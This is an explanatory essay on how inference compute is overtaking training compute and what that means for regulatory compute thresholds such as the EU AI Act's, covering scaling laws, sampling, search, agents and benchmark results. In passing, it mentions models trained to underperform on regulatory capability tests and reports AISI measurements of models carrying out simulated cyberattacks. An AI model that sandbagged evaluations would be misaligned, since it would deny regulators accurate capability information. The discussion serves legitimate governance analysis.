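# The shift from training compute to inference compute, and what it does to compute thresholds

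## What are training compute and inference compute, and why do regulators count the first?

Training compute is the total arithmetic computers perform to produce an AI model. Inference compute is the arithmetic they perform each time someone runs the finished model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, AI advanced over the past decade largely because developers used more training compute. Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most powerful models therefore set compute thresholds, which are cut-offs based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold for reporting duties at 10²⁶. Since late 2024, developers have also been able to improve results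 by letting a model compute for longer on each task, and training compute does not include this extra computing.

### Three stages

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It goes through three stages: pre-training, post-training and deployment.

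In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

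Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning). Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, learn to do so at this stage. Post-training used to take much less compute than pre-training. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to a 2025 post that the research group Epoch AI wrote jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter.

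When people use a deployed model, its weights stay fixed. Each request triggers inference, in which the model computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and then computes the next. An answer twice as long takes at least twice as much compute.

### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. In both cases, multiplying speed by time gives the total. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰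 FLOP in a week.

For language models there are two handy approximations, both of which follow from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes through a model, each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training costs more. After each prediction the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how every weight should change, and this backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward one. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N for every token of training text. For D training tokens, and T tokens in use:

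training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N must count only the active parameters, meaning the ones a given token passes through.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, gives a sense of the sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. Its training took about 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on an Epoch AI estimate that Ruiloba Portilla (2026) uses in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Suppose the model now writes an answer a million tokens long, about the length of several novels:

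2 × 5.1 billion × 1 million ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP

The training run used about 480 million times as much compute as generating one very long answer.

This sum ignores the extra compute that long contexts require. To produce each token, a model also processes the preceding text through a mechanism called attention, and that work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time. The limit for gpt-oss-120b is 131,072 tokens, so a million-token answer would have to run across at least eight separate contexts. Half of the model's 36 layers attend to the whole context, and the other half look back only 128 tokens, a technique that Epoch AI explains keeps the compute per token roughly constant. With those dimensions, the 2020 formula for attention adds about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token at full length, which would triple the compute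 for the answer. The training figure is also uncertain, since Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database as good to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even if both errors were that large and in the same direction, the answer would still take less than a millionth of the compute of the training run.

All of a model's answers together can use more compute than its training did. Dividing one formula by the other cancels the parameter count and shows that this happens once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A popular product can easily pass that mark, and according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the total for systems deployed at scale can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But that compute is spread over millions of unrelated requests, and correcting one customer's spelling doesn't help with the next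 customer's proof. Compute matters for capability when it goes into a single task, and that amount has a lot of room to grow. A user could use a thousand times more than in the example above and still use only about two millionths of the training compute.

### Scaling laws

Regulators became interested in training compute because language models improve predictably as it increases. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute together. When they divided the compute well between size and data, loss varied as compute to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11 percent. The pattern, which researchers call a scaling law, held over many orders of magnitude. Eleven percent is a small gain for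 ten times the money, but developers could plan on it. Better prediction also tended to bring better performance on practical tasks, though less smoothly. For example, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do almost no arithmetic until the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Researchers took longer to settle how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The 2020 results favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. By the formula above, it also needed about a quarter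 as much compute per token to run.

Developers have since exceeded that ratio deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they "overtrain" small models because these need less compute at inference time. gpt-oss-120b may be an extreme case. Under the formula, its estimated training compute implies about 160 trillion tokens, or more than 30,000 per active parameter, but OpenAI discloses only that the data ran to "trillions of tokens", and the estimate may be too high. Even before reasoning models, developers were using more training compute to reduce inference compute, and two models with the same training compute could need quite different amounts of compute to run.

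### The case for a training-compute filter

For a regulator who wants to catch dangerous models early, the best time to demand precautions is before the model exists, when nobody can test it. Training compute is one of the few relevant facts available at that point. A developer planning to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text can multiply those two numbers together, then by six, and see before training starts that the run will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. EU legislators reasoned in the AI Act that providers can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold because training takes so much planning.

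In principle, outsiders can also check the figure afterwards. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and outsiders can convert chip-hours into operations without inspecting the developer's code or data. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth above Epoch AI's estimate. This is close enough to place the model below the EU threshold, but would not be for a model right at it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

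Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, consider the most important property of training compute to be that it tracks capability. This also makes a threshold hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will get a weaker model with the same methods. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run, so universities and small firms fall below a high threshold.

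Regulators could instead measure capability directly, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* grants that capability tests correspond more closely to risk. But the tests come after the developer has already paid to train the model. They are also expensive and unstandardised, and a developer could train a model to underperform on the ones that trigger regulation. It is also far harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. The article proposes using both measures, with compute determining which models are tested.

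Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk", because it correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They would use it to decide whom to look at, and leave the choice of most safety measures to closer evaluation. The Institute for Law and AI's article calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and gives an example of the specialised models it can miss because they can need very little compute. Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how governments might regulate inference, still accepts training thresholds as a useful pre-screen, but observes that no existing regime attaches any obligation to inference.

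Heim and Koessler went further and recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most 14 percent excluding a small robotics model. The published scaling laws described pre-training, and developers fine-tune the same base model so often that recounting each time would be a nuisance. They knew that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so they wanted evaluators to test the improved model. They accepted that pre-training might come to matter less, but expected any such change to be gradual. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* had already pointed out that developers could shift spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system with less training compute. It said regulators could probably do little about this because companies rarely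 published their inference figures.

Thresholds based on training compute assume that a model's capability is largely fixed once training ends or, as Ruiloba Portilla puts it, that training compute "bounds" what a model can eventually do. If that holds, it makes sense to measure once, at the end of training, and to treat later use as drawing on abilities the model already has. But generating a million extra tokens takes almost no compute compared with a training run. If extra compute on that scale raises capability much, a model well below a threshold could perform like one well above it for anyone willing to pay for long answers.

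## How does extra inference compute make a model more capable?

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question. gpt-oss-120b, for example, passes every token through the same 36 layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and build on them, as a person multiplying 17 by 24 might write down 340 and 68 before adding them. A longer answer therefore allows a longer calculation. Users can also run several attempts and keep the best one. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into long chains of thought, parallel attempts, tree search and multi-turn correction. Agents, which use tools and work through a task over many turns, can combine all four.

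### Longer chains of reasoning

Users of earlier models could often get better answers by asking the model to show its working. OpenAI trained o1, which it announced in September 2024, to write out its working unprompted and at much greater length. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to break problems into simpler steps, correct its mistakes and change approach when one failed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the US, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used to answer the questions.

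At its highest inference setting, o1 averaged 74 percent on the 2024 exams, against 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. That gap reflects both better training and longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects for another pair of models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the older Sonnet that he assumed it was built from. On a set of hard maths problems, he estimated that the reasoning model would score 6 percentage points higher than the older one with the same number of tokens. Reasoning chains up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Longer reasoning also accounted for most of the gain on the two other tests he checked. These estimates depend on his assumption about the older model and on a straight line fitted through a few points, but 28 is far enough above 6 that longer reasoning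 could still account for most of the gain on the maths problems even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

Long chains of reasoning are slow because the model must finish each token before it starts the next. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI on visual puzzles, found that o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 puzzles, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes. Separate attempts can run at the same time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on maths problems in which a vote among parallel answers reached the same accuracy as one longer chain up to 1.6 times faster, although the vote used more tokens.

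### Many attempts

A model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. It takes about 460 attempts to reach 99 percent.

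A real test contains problems of very different difficulty. Here is what the formula gives for three problems that the model solves on 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent of attempts:

| Attempts | 10% problem | 1% problem | 0.1% problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 88% |

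Each tenfold increase brings the next problem within reach, and the average climbs by between 21 and 33 points each time.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on real tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They called the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage" (c), and it often followed the curve c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt each. If every bug had carried the same 15.9 percent chance, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the model's chances on many of the bugs must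 have been tiny or zero. More attempts don't help on a problem the model has no chance of solving. The Pythia models, which had little code in their training data, solved none of the competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts at each.

Coverage is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A software project's tests can check a bug fix automatically, and programs such as Lean can check a formal proof, but ordinary maths questions have no such checker. When Brown and colleagues had the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct make 10,000 attempts at such questions instead of 100, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They then tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. With the best of these methods, a hundred times the compute raised the share of questions answered correctly only from 40.50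 to 41.41 percent.

Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40 percent of attempts are right and the errors are scattered, a large vote will almost always find the right answer. If 10 percent are right and 30 percent make the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to be chosen. On the AIME, o1's most common answer was often the right one, and a vote among 64 answers raised its score from 74 to 83 percent. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers and ranked them with a learned scoring function, the score reached 93 percent.

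OpenAI's test of a version of o1 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems showed the value of a checker even more clearly. Under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, using a selection procedure to choose which candidates to submit. Random choice would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal cutoff. It needed no selection procedure in that case because the contest's grader did the selecting.

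Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

### Guided search

Repeated sampling wastes compute on finishing attempts that went wrong near the start. A search can drop these attempts early if it has a way to score partial solutions. Game-playing programs have long worked this way. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, called its neural network thousands of times to look ahead before choosing a move.

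Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested search on 500 competition maths questions with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a process reward model, which estimates from each intermediate step how likely the solution is to end up correct. With a budget of 16 attempts, their "beam search" could run as follows:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
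2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again.
4. Scoring and continuing repeat until the solutions are complete, and the reward model helps choose the final answer.

With small compute budgets, beam search clearly beat choosing among complete independent attempts. As the budget grew, the advantage shrank and often reversed. The reward model was imperfect, so more intensive search more often found solutions that scored well but were wrong. Some of these were padded with repetitive steps, and others were only a step or two long. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worse than the simpler methods for the same compute.

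Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers. On easy questions, the model did best when all the compute went into successive revisions, presumably because its first attempt was already nearly right. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. About 38 percent of correct answers became incorrect at the next revision, so the system had to select an answer from the whole sequence.

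Choosing the method according to each question's difficulty could equal or nearly equal the results of independent sampling with a quarter of the compute, for instance 16 attempts instead of 64. This saving excludes the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute. On the easier questions, extra inference could let the small model outperform one about 14 times larger. On the hardest fifth, no search method made much progress.

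### Steady lines and steep costs

In OpenAI's chart of o1's test-time compute, scores rise in a fairly straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that such charts make the results look better than they are. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, going from 40 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much compute. On a linear axis with the starting budget one millimetre from the origin, the 80 percent result would be ten metres away.

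The repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues look much the same on this kind of axis, and so would the averages in the table above. A straight line therefore cannot show whether a reasoning model does better than repeated sampling. Ord guessed that o1 did, but OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) later estimated that climbing from 20 to 80 percent on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) usually takes about 100 times the inference compute.

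OpenAI's next model, o3, provided figures for both score and cost. In December 2024 the company had ARC Prize test a preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two settings on 100 unpublished puzzles:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
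| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both columns work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts of the same length. The 11.8-point gain took about 170 times as many tokens. For comparison, ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve a puzzle. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent, but more inference accounts for only part of the difference, because OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 released in April 2025 was a different version and scored 41 percent at low compute and 53 percent at medium, according to the news site The Decoder.

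Such costs can fall quickly. In January 2025, Ord expected the price of that high-compute result to fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in about five years. By December 2025, ARC Prize had reported, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than the o3 preview a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, prices fall because developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones (distillation), better software reduces the cost of each token, and newer models can reach the same result in fewer tokens. An expensive high-compute result therefore often shows what ordinary users will later be able to afford.

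### Agents that work for hours

An agent is a model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes into the text the model reads on its next turn. An agent can run its code, see it fail and try something else, which gives it feedback that a model answering from memory lacks. When the text nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the surrounding software can replace the older part with a summary so that the agent can continue. This lets a single attempt use tens of millions of tokens.

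The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made some of the most detailed measurements. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with token budgets well beyond the usual ones. The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain in points |
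|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks seem insensitive to compute mainly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on them by about 25 percent.

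McFadyen and colleagues scored the models generously, allowing repeated submissions and giving credit if any was right, so these curves measure something close to coverage and can never fall. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each submission was correct. Further submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with that feedback, against 9.3 without it. Few real users can provide such feedback. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

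Cyberattacks are different because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier AISI study of that network and an industrial one, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

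Some of the extra compute is used because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the term "inference scaling" should apply only when a gain comes from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. Using more compute on a 14-hour task than on a 2-hour one doesn't by itself qualify, since a person would also need longer. AISI's figures partly fit this view, because the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. In the cyber results, the budget grew 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold, so the token budget per hour of human work roughly tripled, which is far less than the 170-fold increase in the o3 test.

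Newer models also gain more from a large inference budget. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while those of later models generally kept improving. Testing only at a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next.

How software handles a model's reasoning can matter more than how much the model reasons. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort for $38,166 and 62.7 percent at maximum effort for $26,098. The maximum-effort run used more reasoning per move but cost less, probably because better plans needed fewer moves.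 With OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's reasoning between turns, Astra scored 98 percent even at low effort, for $21,298.

Developers also run agents in large teams. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company used its Claude models to search DNA databases for unknown families of proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent more than two years of nonstop work. The job suits a team because a database is easy to divide into parts. The agents found an enzyme system beside a pattern of repeated DNA resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system does.

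Credit for the discovery is disputed. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people steered the search. If so, the number of agents contributed less to the discovery than the headline figure implies. We also can't tell from one success what 95 agents would have found.

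### Where extra compute stops helping

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time and methodical thought. HealthBench, which grades replies to patients and clinicians against doctors' guidelines, fits neither description well. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off on it within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission instead of the best one, scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

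Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to provoke this. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning lengthened. It tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt, and longer reasoning gave it more chances to do so. When the distractions were snippets of code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent.

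The most dramatic result is harder to interpret. The researchers let models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and sorted them from shortest to longest. When questions contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, was right 70 percent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 percent in its longest. Longer reasoning may have confused the model, but confusion may also have made it reason longer. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such drop. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning under both procedures, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

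In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models shifted from sensible predictors to plausible but misleading ones. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant information in the questions, stayed high however long the models reasoned.

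## Is the new compute being spent in training or in use?

A company can let its model think for longer about a customer's problem. It can also let the model think for longer about practice problems inside the company, then train a model on the results. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) calls the first "inference-at-deployment" and the second "inference-during-training". He argues that regulators face quite different problems depending on which grows.

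The extra capability from inference at deployment lasts only as long as someone pays for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If a new model needs 100 times the usual inference to perform at its best, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and early users may pay more for its work than they would pay a person. Ord thinks governments could then examine the model before it had much effect. Stealing the weights would also be less attractive, because a thief who wanted to run the model at scale would still have to pay for the inference. But a thief who wanted only a few good answers about a biological weapon could afford them, and could get them from less heavily trained models.

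When developers use inference during training, the improvement ends up in the weights, and every copy has it without needing extra compute to run. The extra compute helps to produce the model, so a threshold on training compute can in principle count it. The EU's threshold brings oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could keep improving a model internally while outsiders judged the state of the art by its older products. Ord worries about this secrecy and thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

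Ord expects companies to do both.

### Training runs since GPT-4

The compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Ord's case for a new era begins with signs that this growth had slowed. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI's overview of its findings.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
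|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Not given in the overview |

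If training compute had grown fivefold a year after GPT-4, the largest runs two and a half years later would have used 56 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. Most state-of-the-art models from that period used less than three times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Some developers did keep scaling up, and xAI's Grok-3 used about 22 times GPT-4's compute, but the largest runs no longer reliably produced the best models.

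GPT-4.5 became the symbol of this change. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* defends the model by comparing it with Llama 3. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. It presumably improved its methods little in that time, so the models' scores give a rough measure of how much extra pre-training compute improves performance. By that measure, GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did about as well as expected, or better. Both accounts can be true, because a model can gain what the trend predicts from ten times the compute and still be a poor use of that compute if a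 method that needs less gains more.

Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4.5 used only three times as much training compute as GPT-4 can't settle the argument, because Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores. A model that scored badly for its compute would get a low estimate. When Epoch tested the method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT had used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes the change to new returns from post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had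 spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in theory have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it faced competition in coding and didn't have time for the additional experiments and training tasks required. Its total spending on research compute was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

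Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be brief. Developers could expand post-training with little extra compute only because it started so small. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 percent of pre-training compute to parity in eight months. After that, a developer would have to nearly triple its total training compute to triple post-training. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

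Outsiders can't easily check whether growth has resumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that there is little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. The Epoch overview is recent enough to link to polling data from July 2026, but it still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. It also puts growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year, but that is an average over the whole period and would hide a recent slowdown.

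The chips for a larger run certainly exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years before. Suppose it gave a tenth of them to one training run for 90 days, at 20 percent of their peak 8-bit speed:

174,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

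That equals the training compute of Grok 4 and leaves nine-tenths of the chips free. Some developer has probably exceeded Grok 4's training compute since, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

### Where the companies' compute goes

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving its products, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. In 2024, a larger share had gone to research. Anthropic leaned further towards research in 2025, with a split of about 60 to 40 between training and inference spending by Epoch's estimate. The estimate uses reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and earned $4.5 billion in revenue at a gross margin of 40 percent. It treats the remaining 60 percent of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference.

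Most research compute spending does not go to the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI's share was still about a tenth in 2025, final runs took only about 5 percent of all its compute spending. They probably took a larger share of its computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than carefully planned final runs do.

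None of this measures inference at deployment in Ord's sense. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and it could double its serving compute by doubling its customers, without lengthening its answers. The research half also includes a lot of inference. The split between research and serving can change too, because both use the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours.

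More recent figures show growth but don't separate training from inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how fast chips pass data to each other, so a count of operations per second can understate how much more inference new hardware allows.

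### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text that already exists, whereas in reinforcement learning it must first generate the text. It might attempt a maths problem 64 times. A checker marks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts new problems. Each attempt is ordinary inference, and if the developer uses a reward model to mark the attempts, that model has to run too.

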